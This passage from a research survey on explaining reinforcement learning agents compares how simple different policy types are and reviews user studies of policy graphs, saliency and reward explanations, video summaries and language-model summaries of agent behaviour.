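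Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 policies of four types: linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees that test weighted sums, and small neural networks. Ordinary trees were easier to simulate than neural networks when judged by calculation time, but when judged by program size, neural networks could be easier than trees with a similar number of parameters. No type offered the best balance of simplicity and reward on every task. A small neural network did best on Lunar Lander and a tree did best on Pong.

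The number of values describing the environment's state best predicted how simple a good policy could be. It accounted for 81% of the total importance of the environment's features in predicting calculation time, and 36% in predicting program size. Fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 values, but none of the simple policies solved Seaquest, which has 180. These values are all observed, and the policies have no memory. A person stepping through a policy for a hidden state also has to update its memory at every step, so the effort per episode matters more.

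Measurements in bytes and seconds don't capture whether the parts of a policy make sense to a person. Even a small state machine may be hard to understand if its states merge unrelated scenes. As with the sparse-autoencoder benchmarks, researchers need to check the measure before they rely on small differences. Kohler and colleagues found that their measures agreed with earlier user studies on some points, such as the readability of small trees. Ringer and Tokic, who count leaves instead, say that user studies are still needed to find out which measures match human understanding.

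### What user studies have tested

User studies are uncommon in research on explaining reinforcement learning agents. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counted 238 papers, of which only 55 included one.

The study closest to Nishimori and colleagues' graphs is *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023). Its method, CAPS, groups similar states from fewer than 500 recorded steps and draws the groups as a graph, labelling each node with phrases that users supply, such as "car moves right". Participants who weren't experts in reinforcement learning correctly identified the agent's state and next action 80% of the time with CAPS and 10% of the time with the next best method. Much of this gain may come from the labels, since Liu and colleagues criticise one of the earlier methods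 for leaving its nodes unlabelled. Labels are harder to provide for an agent's memory, because users can't see what it represents.

A wrong answer in such a study can come from the explanation or from the reader. Suppose the agent has two possible actions. If a summary predicts the agent's choice 75% of the time and readers apply it correctly 98% of the time, they will be right about 74% of the time. If a machine predicts the choice 99% of the time but nobody can follow it, readers will have to guess and will be right half the time. Comparing readers' answers with both the explanation's predictions and the agent's actions would separate the two sources of error. Liu and colleagues tested the fidelity of their graphs separately, which helps distinguish them.

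Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied teams in which each agent observes only its surroundings. Their diagrams show which agents complete each task and which tasks must come before others. If recordings of the team don't settle the order of two tasks, the written explanation uses the word "may". Participants answered questions about the teams significantly more accurately with these diagrams and explanations, and rated their understanding higher. The diagrams show where the order of tasks is uncertain, but not what any agent believes about the things it can't see.

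Other studies tested explanations without graphs. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) divided 124 people into four groups and asked them about an agent in a simple strategy game. One type of explanation highlighted the parts of the screen the agent focused on, and another showed bars for the kinds of reward it expected. Only the group that received both understood the agent significantly better than the group that received neither. So more information can help, even though people have more to read.

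Video summaries show selected moments of an agent's behaviour. Amitai and Amir (2021) warn in *I Don't Think So* that if agents act alike in the moments an algorithm rates as important, their summaries can look similar even when their overall abilities differ greatly. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a useful test of whether people have understood such a summary. Participants rank the agent's priorities, and researchers can check the ranking.

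People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for such tests. In *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), 75.5% of participants preferred summaries written by a language model to explanations that demonstrated the agent's behaviour. This shows which format people like, but a fluent summary can be wrong. In Pierson's *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations*, the trust people reported did not directly correlate with how well they answered questions about the agents.

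None of these studies tests whether people can follow an agent's estimate of a continuous hidden state, and no other study seems to either. Liu and colleagues' participants worked with states the agent observes, and Boggess and colleagues asked about separate tasks and their order. It is therefore unknown whether people would predict a drone's thrust better from a graph with ten payload categories or from a single axis and a formula.
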